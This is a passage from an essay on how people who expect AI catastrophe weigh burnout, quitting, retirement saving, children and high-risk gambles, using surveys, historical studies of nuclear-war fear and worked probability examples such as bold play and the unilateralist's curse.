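The most relevant figures come from a survey of around 80 people that the researcher Spencer Greenberg discussed on a podcast in 2026. The respondents worked on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and other causes they considered high-impact.

| Reported by respondents | Share |
|---|---|
| Trouble leaving work behind at the end of the day | 68% |
| Feeling like an impostor | 60% |
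| Burnout | 59% |
| Feeling guilty | 56% |
| Feeling anxious or worried | 54% |
| Had thought about doing less or leaving | 45% |
| Feeling lonely or isolated | 32% |
| Feeling hopeless or depressed | 29% |
| Being afraid of death | 22% |

Hopelessness or depression was about half as common as burnout, and the most common complaint was being unable to stop working. Few respondents seemed to have a clinical disorder. These results suggest that exhaustion may threaten the field more than despair does. But the sample was small and self-selected, and people working on animal welfare may feel hopeless about something other than AI.

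The survey also covered only people who were still working, so it missed anyone who had left because they thought the cause was lost. The same problem affects AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, which reports that alignment researchers generally do not believe current research is on track to solve alignment. That finding shows that pessimists can stay in the field, but not how many others left.

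It is also unclear whether thinking about extinction is what wears people down. A commenter on the survey pointed out that young academics report similar strain, and that AI safety shares many of the causes, including short fellowships, scarce permanent jobs and constant applications. Another replied that AI safety is comparatively well funded, so if its workers do as badly as academics, the subject itself may be adding to the strain. Comparing safety researchers with other AI researchers on similar contracts would help separate the two explanations.

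In *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, a senior programme manager suggests that the subject itself might cause burnout. People who believe their work could help prevent extinction always have a reason to do more and find time off hard to justify, so they can burn out without working especially long hours. If that is right, a rule against ever resting causes more resignations than it prevents, and Yudkowsky's decision to ease off was a reasonable way to stay in the field.

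### When quitting is right

The simplest defence of quitting rests on a view most people hold, that morality permits someone to refuse a large sacrifice even when it would do others a great deal of good. On this view a researcher may leave AI safety to teach music whether p(doom) is 5% or 95%, and she does not have to show that the cause is lost. If her chance of making a difference is smaller, her sacrifice would do less expected good, so the case for leaving is stronger. The permission has limits. A firefighter may change careers but shouldn't leave in the middle of a fire, and an engineer who alone understands a safety system owes her colleagues a proper handover.

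Others may also do the work better. The person in the earlier example does work worth 8,000 lives in expectation. If a successor would do the job 90% as well, her leaving would mean 800 fewer lives saved. But if exhaustion has halved her contribution, the successor would save 7,200 lives to her 4,000, and she does more good by leaving. This assumes that somebody suitable wants the job, which is a safer assumption for a popular research post than for an unusual role that took years to grow into.

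The case against quitting is strongest where leaving is hard to undo. Yudkowsky argued that if humanity survives, it will probably be because something unexpected made the problem easier and people were in a position to use it. Someone who has left may no longer have the skills, contacts and trust needed to do so. Suppose an ordinary year of a policy adviser's work is worth 1 unit, and a year in which governments suddenly want advice is worth 100. If there is a 5% chance each year that governments suddenly want advice, the average year is worth 5.95 units (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100). An adviser who judges the job by a typical year would undervalue it about sixfold.

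The numbers are invented, and a person who could return within weeks would lose much less. But something like this happened to MIRI. Its research programme had failed and it had cut its spending, but it still had staff and a reputation when public interest in AI risk jumped in 2023. If its leaders had closed it in 2021, they would have had to rebuild it before they could advise anyone. It is much less certain that their advice has changed what governments do.

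Anyone who thinks the cause is lost has reason to doubt that conclusion, because expert estimates of p(doom) range so widely that a confident 99% is hard to defend, and exhaustion can make any project look hopeless. A few months' leave or a part-time role would let a tired researcher find out whether the odds look the same after a rest, and would keep her job open in case they don't. If she still wants to go, she can train a successor and stay in touch with a few former colleagues, which would make it easier to come back.

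## Living as if there were no future: spending, saving, study and family

A person can work hard to prevent AI doom and still not save for old age. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares, the president of MIRI, still has the retirement account he opened at Google but stopped paying into it about ten years ago. Soares thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than a decade left.

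Live-now reasoning can make a decision like this look obvious. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. AI will probably kill everyone before my long-term plans pay off.
2. A benefit is worth less to me if I will probably be dead before it arrives.
3. I could enjoy today whatever time or money I put into those plans.
4. So I should enjoy it today.

A benefit is worth less to someone who will probably not live to see it, but it may still be worth waiting for, so the conclusion doesn't follow without numbers. "Long-term plans" is also vague, since a degree may pay off in two years and a pension in forty. Enjoyment is only one alternative to saving. Soares could say that he gives up his pension to spend more on preventing doom, which is a different argument.

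### Weighing the future by the chance of living to see it

The economist Menahem Yaari worked out in 1965 how a rational person should plan their spending when they don't know how long they will live. They should multiply the enjoyment they expect from each future year by the chance of being alive then, and divide their money between the years so that the total is as large as possible.

Suppose a woman has $100,000, no other income, and two equal periods of life to spend it on, now and later. She has a chance s of being alive later. Assume that her satisfaction grows with the logarithm of her spending, which means that each doubling adds the same amount whether she starts out poor or rich. Assume also that she cares about the later period as much as the present one, provided she lives to see it. If she spends c dollars now, her expected satisfaction is

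ln(c) + s × ln(100,000 − c).

An extra dollar now adds 1/c to this. An extra dollar later adds 1/(100,000 − c), but only if she is alive, so it counts for s times as much. She can't improve on her plan once the two are equal, that is, when 1/c = s/(100,000 − c). Solving for c gives

c = 100,000 / (1 + s).

| Chance of being alive later | Share to spend now | Share to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
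| 90% | 53% | 47% |
| 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 10% | 91% | 9% |
| 1% | 99% | 1% |

Live-now reasoning is therefore partly right. A woman who learns that her chance of survival is 50%, not 100%, should raise her present spending by a third, from $50,000 to about $67,000. But even with only a 10% chance, she should save about $9,000, because surviving with no money would be so bad.

Interest would not change these shares. It makes saving more rewarding, but it also lets her save less and live equally well later, and with logarithmic satisfaction the two effects cancel out. Her attitude to poverty matters more. If her satisfaction follows −1/c, which makes being poor worse relative to being rich, the share to spend now is 1/(1 + √s), or 59% at even odds of survival and 76% at a 10% chance. A state pension would lead her to spend more now, since she would have less need of her own savings.

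People can partly insure against not knowing when they will die. An annuity pays its surviving members out of what the dead ones leave behind, so if half the members die, the survivors can get about twice what they put in. This higher return helps make up for the chance of dying before spending the money. No insurer can offer it against extinction, because everyone would die together, so nothing offsets the chance that doom comes before the money is spent. Doom also weakens the case for saving for one's children more than a parent's illness does, since it would kill the children too.

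The example also assumes that money will still be useful if she survives, which some people who are very optimistic about AI deny.

### Retirement saving

In January 2026 Elon Musk told podcast listeners not to worry about saving for a retirement ten or twenty years away. *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he expects AI to surpass the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. He thinks AI and robots will go on to produce so much that everyone can have whatever they want, with or without savings.

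Savings would be useless in both the abundant future Musk expects and the doom Soares expects. Suppose someone gives doom a 40% chance, abundance for everyone a 30% chance, and a future in which people still need their own money the remaining 30%. Only that last 30% gives them a reason to save, so under the formula they should spend 77% now, compared with 63% if they expected to need their own money in every future without doom.

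In *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, the columnist Allison Schrager (2026), who calls herself an AI optimist, argues that AI could make Americans richer and healthier but can't suspend the basic laws of economics. She is betting on American growth herself through an index fund, which suggests a further reply to Musk. If AI makes companies far more profitable, the profits will go to their owners, so an optimist has reason to own more shares. Musk's advice makes sense only if she also trusts governments to spread the gains.

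Savings could even become more valuable, because a worker who lost her wages to AI while food and rent still cost money would need her savings more. Many people would be very vulnerable financially if Musk were wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55% of American adults had enough emergency savings to cover three months of expenses.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, has given more than one reason for not using a 401(k), the main American workplace retirement account. In Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023), he said that he thought the long-run risk of catastrophe was substantial and that he wanted quick access to his money. Wanting quick access is a reason to save in a different account, not to save less. Two years later he told Wong (2025), in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*,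 that he expected full automation by the time he could draw on a pension, "if we're around". Tangermann, in *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*, then reported that Hendrycks expected humanity to be gone by his retirement. Soares gave Wong a simpler reason, that he didn't expect the world to be around.

Fear of AI doom is less of a reason to avoid retirement accounts than it may seem, because Americans can usually empty an old account early if they pay income tax and a 10% penalty. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made this point in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), where he advised readers who feared AI to keep saving much as they otherwise would. He added that assets also give people more influence over how things turn out, whether or not they ever retire.

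But a saver has to weigh what she loses if she stops and doom doesn't come. Tiarsmith (2026), in *Former Google Engineer Says He Stopped Saving For Retirement*, asks readers to imagine living on the average retiree's Social Security check of $2,095, and points out that people who don't contribute also give up their employer's matching payments.

A worker who stops saving can lose a lot in both employer matching and investment growth. If her employer adds a dollar for every dollar she saves, her money doubles at once, so even with a 50% chance of doom she can expect to get back as much as she put in, before any growth. If she saves $5,000 a year for thirty years at 5% above inflation, she ends up with about $332,000. Skipping the first ten years cuts her contributions by a third but reduces the final sum by about half, to $165,000.

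Soares's choice may be reasonable on his estimate, because his old Google account may already hold as much as he should keep under the formula. A 25-year-old with no savings who copied him would take a much bigger risk, even if she shared his p(doom).

### "If you expect doom, why do you save?"

Sceptics often point to retirement saving as evidence that people who predict doom don't really believe it. The psychologist Paul Bloom described a computer science professor who told a festival audience that AI had a 99% chance of making humanity extinct in about ten years. When Bloom asked whether he was saving for retirement or his children's education, the professor avoided the question. Bloom suspected that the belief had no effect on how the professor lived. The economists Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen have also challenged people who predict doom to bet money on their predictions.

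The challenge is fair to the professor who puts doom at 99%. Under the logarithmic formula he should spend nearly everything within the decade, and he owes his audience some explanation if he doesn't. But someone who puts doom at 10% should spend 53% now, compared with 50% for someone with no such fear, a difference no observer would notice. Most AI researchers who worry about doom give estimates closer to 10% than to 99%, so the fact that they have pensions is poor evidence that they are insincere.

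Even someone who thinks AI doom is very likely can have reasons to keep saving as usual. A person who empties a pension to pay for one last trip will find it harder to persuade a politician to take them seriously. They may also have a spouse who disagrees about the risk and has an equal claim on the money. Habit probably explains a good deal of this saving too, since workers often join a pension scheme by default and never think about it again.

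Others defend saving by "playing to your outs", the card player's strategy that Ladish recommended for work on AI risk. They argue that if there is a 95% chance that everyone dies, one should plan for the other 5%, when the savings will be useful. This takes the card game too literally, because a player gains nothing from enjoying a hand she loses, while a person still benefits from five good years before she dies. Someone with a 5% chance of survival should keep about 5% of her money for it, and the strategy doesn't justify keeping half.

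Caplan made a bet with Yudkowsky, paying him $100 up front. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity is still around in 2030. Caplan had to pay first because Yudkowsky wins only if everyone dies, and Yudkowsky could not collect then. The stock market is a poor place to bet on extinction for the same reason. An investor who bets against AI companies profits only if their shares fall while the market still exists, and may run out of money first if the shares keep rising.

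For Yudkowsky, the bet works like a loan that he needn't repay if the world ends. The same is true of any loan, which suggests a rule for borrowing. Someone with a steady income should borrow to spend more now only if the debt will grow by a factor of less than 1/s, where s is their chance of surviving until they have to repay it. With a 50% chance of surviving ten years, they can accept a debt that doubles in that time, or interest of about 7% a year above inflation. Credit card interest is usually much higher. The rule also assumes that borrowers bear the whole cost, which they don't if a partner or parent has guaranteed the loan.

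Sceptics might also look at whether people who expect AI doom buy bunkers. In 2016 Sam Altman of OpenAI told the *New Yorker* that he had guns, gold, antibiotics and land to fly to in case of a super-contagious virus, nuclear war or an attack by AI. But when a reporter for The Atlantic asked the head of an American bunker company in 2023 whether any customers had named AI as their reason for buying, he couldn't think of any (*It's a Weird Time to Be a Doomsday Prepper*, 2023). The reporter found this odd, given how loudly Silicon Valley was warning about AI. It would make more sense if people thought that a superintelligence able to kill everyone else would also find them in a bunker.

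### What people do when they expect a short future

The best historical parallel is the fear of nuclear war. In Gallup polls cited in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992), 52% of Americans at the end of 1983 thought there was at least an even chance of a world war within ten years, and by 1989 only 29% did. If fear of war led people to live for the present, they should have saved less when they were more afraid.

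The economist Joel Slemrod looked for this pattern in three ways. He started, in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), with private saving in the United States after the Second World War. He measured fear by press coverage of nuclear war and by the Doomsday Clock, which the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set closer to midnight when they judge the danger greater. In all his tests, a greater threat went with much less saving, after allowing for the usual economic causes. He rightly did not regard the tests as conclusive, since a single country's history offers few separate episodes of fear to compare, and many other things changed between them.

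He then compared countries in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, using Gallup surveys from 1981 to 1984 in twenty countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. A 10% increase in the share of people who thought a world war likely was associated with a fall of 4.1 percentage points in the net private saving rate, which would take a rate of 12% down to about 8%. That is suspiciously large, and with only twenty countries, a few unusual ones could produce much of the effect.

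The surveys of individuals are stronger evidence. Bruce Russett and Slemrod used telephone interviews from April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving and more likely to be drawing down their savings. They also planned to save less in the future, relative to what they actually saved. The link remained after the researchers controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics, but an unmeasured trait, such as a gloomy or impulsive temperament, could still cause both the fear and the low saving.

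Nuclear war never came, and an American who was 35 in 1983 and had stopped saving because she expected it turned 65 in 2013 with less money than she might have had. That doesn't prove she reasoned badly, because a person can lose a fair bet without having made a mistake, but it does show how people who bet on a short future can end up poorer if they survive.

People also misjudge how likely they are to die from more ordinary causes. Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019), in *YOLO*, surveyed Americans about their chances of survival and found that the young underestimated them and the old overestimated them. An earlier draft of the paper reports that a 28-year-old man has a 99.4% chance of living another five years but puts it at 92.8%, so he thinks he is twelve times as likely to die in that time as he really is.

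The researchers put these beliefs into a standard economic model of how people spend and save over a lifetime. With them, the young in the model saved 26% less than they would have with accurate beliefs, and the model fitted actual spending much better. The 26% comes from a simulation, but people's survival beliefs were also correlated with their savings in the survey data.

The draft traces the error to people giving too much weight to the most striking causes of death. If that is right, people who read about AI doom every day may overestimate the danger, just as young people overestimate their chance of dying in an accident, since few causes of death are more striking. Even a small error would matter, because the 28-year-old's mistake is only seven percentage points over five years.

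Huntington's disease offers a cleaner comparison. It usually starts in middle age and is fatal, and the child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey (2013) compared people who had the same risk at birth but learned different things about whether they carried the mutation. Those with shorter life expectancies completed less education and job training. The researchers also looked at smoking and cancer screening to see whether these people took less care of their health.

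A carrier has better reason to shorten their plans than most people who fear AI, because a genetic test is reliable and the disease has a fairly predictable course, while nobody has a reliable test for AI doom. The study shows that people do shorten their plans when their lives are likely to be short, and that doing so can be sensible, but it isn't evidence of how people respond to a forecast that experts dispute.

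People may shorten their plans even when they don't expect to die early. Seung Hyeong Lee and Younggeun Yoo (2025) found that as Americans' chances of ever owning a home fell, they spent more relative to their wealth, put less effort into work and made riskier investments. They behaved much like people who see no point in planning for old age, though they still had a retirement to pay for. The study suggests that some of the young people who say they aren't saving because of AI had already lost a reason to save.

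Nobody seems to have published a similar study of p(doom) and saving. The known cases come from journalists, who look for people who have done something unusual.

### When doom is due

The case for living only in the present depends heavily on when AI will outdo humans, and forecasts range from the late 2020s, through Musk's date of 2030, to the middle of the century and beyond. In *Success without Dignity?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, a commentator says that anyone who doesn't expect powerful AI until 2035 now counts as an "AI bear", though five years earlier most people would have said 2050 or later.

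In the survey of AI researchers that Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, respondents on average gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task. They put the 50% date for machines being able to take over every occupation at 2116. These dates look inconsistent, since an occupation is little more than a bundle of tasks, and much of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording of the questions. AI has also improved a great deal since 2023, and the same people might give earlier dates today. A single year from a forecast like this is therefore a very uncertain basis for planning a pension.

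The arrival of powerful AI is also not the same as doom. The 52% of Americans who feared a world war in 1983 were right that the weapons existed, but no world war followed. An AI system could likewise outperform people at every task for years before anything killed them, if anything ever did.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) argues more generally for scepticism about predictions of doom. People have predicted that nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming would each destroy civilisation, and none has. The essay accepts that each prediction should be judged on its own reasoning, but takes the number of failures as a sign that something other than evidence keeps producing such predictions.

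The record of failed predictions is a weaker guide to extinction than it seems, because nobody would be left to write about an extinction forecast that came true. That doesn't explain the failed predictions of mass famine and exhausted resources, since those disasters would have left plenty of survivors. A reasonable person might take the record as a reason to lower a high p(doom), or at least to doubt a forecast that names the year.

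The table below shows how the timing of the risk affects three plans. A degree pays off over forty working years, starting two years from now. A child born a year from now has eighteen years of childhood. A pension pays for twenty-five years of retirement, starting thirty years from now. Each figure is the number of those years that a person can expect to see, ignoring every cause of death except doom.

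| Risk of doom | Working years after a degree | Years of childhood | Years of retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 18 | 25 |
| 10% every ten years | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 50% every ten years | 12 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 50% in the next ten years, then none | 21 | 11 | 12.5 |
| 70% every three years | 1.1 | 1.7 | Almost none |

If the risk of AI doom is 10% every ten years, all three plans keep most of their value, and there is little reason to live as if there were no future. If the risk is 70% every three years, none of the plans keeps much value, and even the degree looks like a poor use of the next two years.

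The two rows that start with a 50% risk both fit Soares's remark about the next ten years, but they differ in what happens afterwards. If the same risk continues for ever, a young worker can expect only a year and a half of retirement, and a pension is close to pointless. If humanity either dies in the next decade or becomes safe, she can expect twelve and a half years of retirement. So two people with the same estimate of the risk over the next decade can reasonably make opposite decisions about saving.

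Which row is more realistic depends on how humanity would survive. If engineers solve alignment and powerful AI systems then prevent dangerous ones, the risk may fall sharply. If governments ban superintelligence by treaty, they will have to keep enforcing the ban, and some risk will remain. Soares wants the treaty, so a small pension makes more sense for him even if he gets it.

### Plans that are hard to undo

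Since nobody knows the date, it matters how much a person would lose by guessing wrong and how easily they could change course. A worker who stops saving can start again next month, losing only the growth and employer payments in between, but other decisions are harder to reverse.

Some students have left university over AI. Joshua Clymer was in his second year of mathematics and computer science at Columbia when he took a gap year and spent part of it at the Center for AI Safety. Marketplace reported in 2023 that he didn't expect to return to Columbia. His officemate had left Stanford for similar reasons. In August 2025 *Forbes* reported on students leaving Harvard and MIT, including one from MIT who had feared she might not live to graduate.

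These students were not choosing enjoyment over work. Clymer wanted to help prevent a catastrophe while he still could, and he also thought AI would very likely take over most jobs within two decades. The second reason is weaker than it sounds. If jobs last twenty more years and a degree takes two, a graduate works eighteen years instead of twenty and needs to earn only about 11% more to make up for the lost years, before fees. If jobs last only five years, she works three years instead of five and needs to earn about 67% more. On his own forecast, then, wanting to help at once was the better reason to leave.

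A student can often limit the damage by taking a leave of absence, which keeps their place open, before deciding whether to leave for good. Leaving does more harm to someone whose new job ends after a year and who must then look for work without a degree, though rich parents or a rare skill make this easier to bear.

Someone who borrows heavily because they expect the world to end by 2030 will still owe the money if it doesn't, and can't recover what they spent on holidays. Bankruptcy offers a way out in some cases, at the lenders' expense. Mowshowitz warned his readers against borrowing on the assumption that they would never have to repay.

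**Health.** Smoking does much of its harm decades later, so it seems less harmful to someone who expects a short future. But an addiction formed now is hard to break if the future turns out to be long. Exercise and sleep make people feel better within weeks, so they are worthwhile even if the future is short. Musk also expects that within about five years AI will give people better medical care than anyone can get today. If there is a fair chance that he is even partly right, people have unusually good reason to stay healthy until then.

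**Children.** Parents can't reverse having a child, and people who wait for the danger to pass may become too old to have one. Mowshowitz advised people to have children if they would otherwise want them. He thought that a short life is better than none, and that children give their parents something to protect.

Someone could object that it is unfair to have a child if one expects the world to end. The strength of the objection depends on the estimated risk. At 10% every ten years, the child has about an 83% chance of reaching eighteen, while at 70% every three years the chance is below 0.1%, and a prospective parent who really believes the higher estimate has a serious reason to hesitate. But for most of history something like half of all children died before they grew up, and few people think the parents wronged their children by having them. Those parents had much less choice about having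 children, which weakens the comparison.

Sharon Korinek and her husband Anton, an economist at the University of Virginia who studies AI, told Marketplace that they weren't saving for their children's college education because they didn't expect the children to go. The money helped pay for an extra, very expensive holiday. They expected economic upheaval more than extinction. If they are wrong, they can still borrow or pay out of their income, but some of the cost will fall on the children, who had no say. Parents who want to act on a view like this could save in an account that isn't restricted to education.

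Some of what live-now reasoning recommends is usually a good choice whether p(doom) is 1% or 90%, such as cutting back on overtime to see more of a young child or visiting an ageing mother this year instead of next. On the podcast, Soares mentioned C.S. Lewis's 1948 essay about living under the threat of the atomic bomb. Lewis wanted people to be playing tennis when the bomb came, not cowering under desks. Soares said he would rather they were lobbying governments for treaties to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. A person can do both, and if the bomb doesn't fall, ordinary pleasures are easier than lobbying to keep up for thirty years.

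Expecting doom soon also tempts people to drop research that could help only in the long run. An example is reprogenetics, which would let parents choose or change some of their future children's genes. Yudkowsky is among those who hope that people much more intelligent than today's could solve alignment. But even if parents could start using reprogenetics in 2032, the first children would not turn 25 until 2057.

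Suppose a scientist thinks there is a 20% chance that nobody will have built superintelligence by the time her work on reprogenetics could pay off. The work would be wasted in the other 80% of cases. But if, given enough time, it would do ten times as much good as another year on a crowded, faster project, it is still worth twice as much in expectation (0.2 × 10 = 2). At a 10% chance the two are equal, and below that she should choose the faster project. The tenfold advantage is a guess, and the calculation leaves out moral objections to the technology, such as the risk to the children and the likelihood that rich parents would get it first.

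A treaty of the kind Soares wants would raise the chance that there will be enough time, and the years gained would be worth less if every slow project had shut down by then.

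## Desperate gambles: when poor odds justify high-risk action

People justify desperate gambles by saying that all is otherwise lost. This reasoning can be sound in gambling and card games, where a losing player should take more risks because playing safe only makes her lose more slowly. Whether it applies to AI doom depends partly on what "risk" means.

A researcher who spends five years on an idea with a 5% chance of working is making a high-variance choice, one whose possible results differ enormously. She may still be careful, taking expert advice and planning to stop if early tests fail. A company that releases a powerful system untested because a rival might release one first, without weighing the danger, is being reckless. Lying to investors about the danger is unethical whether or not the lie works. A plan can be all three at once, but the argument that poor odds justify a gamble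 supports only the high variance.

Bets that are risky for one person can be safer for a whole field. Suppose twenty teams each pursue a different idea with a 5% chance of working, and one success would be enough. If the ideas succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. When the odds look poor, a field should make many bets like these, as long as a failed one wastes only time and money.

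### Why a losing gambler should bet big

Suppose a woman has $100 and needs $800 by morning. Her only way to get it is an American roulette table, where a bet on red wins 18 times out of 38 and pays back double the stake. If she stakes everything each time, she needs three wins in a row, and her chance is (18/38)³, or about 10.6%. If she bets $1 at a time until she has $800 or nothing, her chance is about one in 10^32.

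The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved in 1965 that when every bet is even or unfavourable, no strategy beats staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. They called this bold play. Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, sets out the proof, along with a formula for a gambler who always bets the same amount. If p is the chance of winning a bet, q the chance of losing it, and r = q/p, then a gambler who starts with x bets' worth of money and needs a bets' worth succeeds with probability

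(r^x − 1) / (r^a − 1).

With $50 bets, for instance, x is 2 and a is 16. The table also shows how she would do at a faulty roulette table where she won 20 times out of 38.

| Size of each bet | Chance of reaching $800, winning 18 in 38 | Chance of reaching $800, winning 20 in 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything she has | 10.6% | 14.6% |
| $100 | 8.4% | 17.6% |
| $50 | 5.3% | 23.3% |
| $10 | 0.04% | 65.1% |
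| $1 | One in 10^32 | 99.997% |

At the ordinary table, the casino keeps about 5 cents of every dollar staked. The bold player stakes about $285 on average before the game ends and loses $15, while the cautious player stakes $1,900 on average and loses everything she brought. At the faulty table, the player gains those 5 cents instead, so she does better by betting more often, and bold play wastes her advantage.

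She starts with $100 and needs $800 at both tables, but boldness is right only where each further round is likely to leave her worse off. For AI, someone could argue that every year of competition between companies leaves humanity worse placed, so that patience works like the $1 bets. But if research and public concern are improving the odds a little each year, patience is the better strategy even for someone who thinks humanity will probably die. So a high p(doom) isn't enough to justify boldness without knowing which way the odds are moving.

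### Playing to your outs

Ladish took the idea of outs, the events that could still save a losing player, from *Magic: The Gathering*, a card game in which two players use creatures and spells to reduce each other's life total to zero. Wizards of the Coast, which publishes the game, illustrates the idea with a professional match in which Craig Jones was losing to Olivier Ruel. Jones drew a damaging spell called Char. The obvious play was to kill Ruel's best creature with it, which would have postponed Jones's defeat by a few turns. He aimed it at Ruel instead, which could win him the game only if he then drew another damaging card. He did, and it dealt the last three points he needed.

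Jones gave up very little by taking this chance. Suppose a player can win only if she draws a card that destroys every creature on the table. She should play as if the card were coming, even though it probably isn't, and keep some creatures in her hand. They will help her if she draws the card, and if she doesn't, she will lose however she plays.

In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish applied this to AI. He wrote that a person with no outs should look for some, not settle for the nearest thing to one. That could mean searching for alignment methods, finding unusually talented researchers, or working out policies to slow the race between companies. He thought most crazy or violent plans were stupid and unlikely to work, and wrote that playing to your outs did not justify carrying out bad ones.

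Wizards of the Coast advises a player who is ahead to do the reverse, keeping the game simple, trading off pieces and guarding against the few cards that could still beat her. Someone who puts AI doom at 10% thinks humanity is ahead, so by the same rule they should avoid dramatic action and close off the ways to lose, while someone at 95% should take risks. Two card players in these positions would be in separate matches, but these two people share one future, so the pessimist's gamble endangers the lead the optimist thinks humanity has.

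The publisher also advises a losing player to complicate the game if she can't identify her outs, since her opponent may then make a mistake. That is poor advice for AI, because companies and governments would make many of the extra mistakes.

### Where AI differs from a casino

Bold play is right for the woman at the roulette table partly because she knows the odds, has nothing else to lose and is the only person playing. People who fear AI doom can't count on any of these conditions.

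Anyone can work out the odds at roulette by counting the wheel's 38 pockets, but informed people disagree enormously about p(doom). One commenter on Ladish's post objected that card players know their outs and people dealing with AI do not. People dealing with AI may think they are playing to their only out while ruining several others they haven't noticed. They can make this mistake without consciously deciding that no better approach exists, just by forgetting to ask. Another commenter added that if one of the outs is that the next few turns go less badly than expected, ordinary sensible play is better than almost any dramatic attempt to win.

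**Nothing else to lose.** Suppose humanity's chance of survival is s if nobody takes a particular gamble. The gamble has a chance w of working, which would make survival certain, but if it fails the chance of survival becomes f. The gamble then gives humanity a total chance of w + (1 − w) × f. This is better than s only if

w > (s − f) / (1 − f).

For the woman who will be killed unless she finds $800, both s and f are zero, so any chance is worth taking. Otherwise, the chance of success has to exceed a substantial threshold to justify the gamble.

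| Chance of survival without the gamble | Chance of working it needs if failure halves that | Chance of working it needs if failure means certain doom |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% |

The lower someone thinks humanity's chance of survival is, the smaller the chance of success they need to justify a risky plan, so a mistake about p(doom) can do enormous damage. Suppose a plan has a 2% chance of saving humanity but halves the chance of survival if it fails. Someone who puts survival at 1% should favor the plan, because it raises the chance to about 2.5%. But if the right figure is 50%, the plan cuts it to 26.5%. The possible gain is 1.5 percentage points and the possible loss is 23.5, so they need to be at least 94% sure that the right figure is 1% and not 50%. Given how much experts disagree, very few people could justify being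 that sure.

The calculation also leaves out anyone the plan hurts directly and the years people would have lived before doom. If doom is ten years away, a plan that kills people this year takes a decade of life from each of them.

Measuring progress in log odds can make a gambler more cautious than this formula does. Suppose the chance of survival is 1%, and a gamble has a 10% chance of raising it to 20% and a 90% chance of cutting it to 0.1%. On average, the chance of survival rises to 2.1%. But the average log odds fall from −6.6 to −9.2 bits, because the likely tenfold cut lowers them by about 3.3 bits. Someone maximising average log odds would therefore refuse a gamble that roughly doubles everyone's chance of living. If they calculated the overall chance first and then converted it to log odds, they would accept, so the rule "maximise humanity's log odds" is incomplete unless it specifies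 which calculation to use.

The woman at the roulette table is the only person who can bet her money, but thousands of people could each decide alone to take some drastic step in the name of preventing AI doom. One commenter told Ladish that it is much easier to think of a plan that does huge damage than one that solves the problem, so a slogan can do net harm even if it misleads only a few readers. The reply was that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to carry them out badly. That is some comfort, but a badly executed plan can still hurt people and discredit everyone who shares the planner's fears.

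### When anyone can act alone

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why well-meaning people who decide separately will take harmful actions too often. Suppose twenty people could each take a harmful action, and each has a 5% chance of misjudging it as good. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 64%. The calculation is the same as for the twenty research teams, where one success was enough and failures were harmless. Here, one person's mistake causes the harm even if the other nineteen judge correctly.

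None of the twenty needs to be selfish or stupid. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error, and they act if the estimate is above zero. If the action's harm equals a typical error (one standard deviation), a person working alone acts about 16% of the time, but in a group of four, at least one person acts about half the time. Whoever acts is the person with the highest estimate. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. The landowner Thomas Austin did so, thinking a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

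A person can guard against this without giving up their own opinion. They can share their reasoning with others who could act, to see whether anyone agrees. If they can't, they can ask why they would be the only one of twenty who thinks the plan is good, and raise their standard for acting accordingly. Or they can follow the majority. If the twenty people's errors are independent, the chance that more than half misjudge the action is less than one in a billion.

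People's errors are rarely independent. Twenty people who have read the same posts and live together may all make the same mistake, and a vote among them would then be little better than one person's opinion. Someone considering a desperate gamble learns more by asking a person who accepts that AI is dangerous but has a different background, such as a diplomat or a security engineer.

Always deferring to the majority has drawbacks too. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, and lists people who did great good by acting alone, including Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might not have gone better if people had followed their principle. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War, would probably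 have lost a vote on whether to release them among the officials who had access.

Most of these people would have done limited damage if they had been wrong. If handwashing had been useless, doctors would have lost some time. So the history supports someone like Coxon, who published his fears for anyone to check and dispute, much more than it supports someone who takes an irreversible step on everyone's behalf. One commenter described the compromise as "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally". People would be free to disagree about p(doom) but would make dangerous decisions together.

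The curse also applies when any one participant can block something good. If a treaty to stop superintelligence needed all of twenty governments to sign, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, it would have a 64% chance of failing. Its drafters therefore have reason to let it take effect before everyone has signed.

### Betting on convenient assumptions

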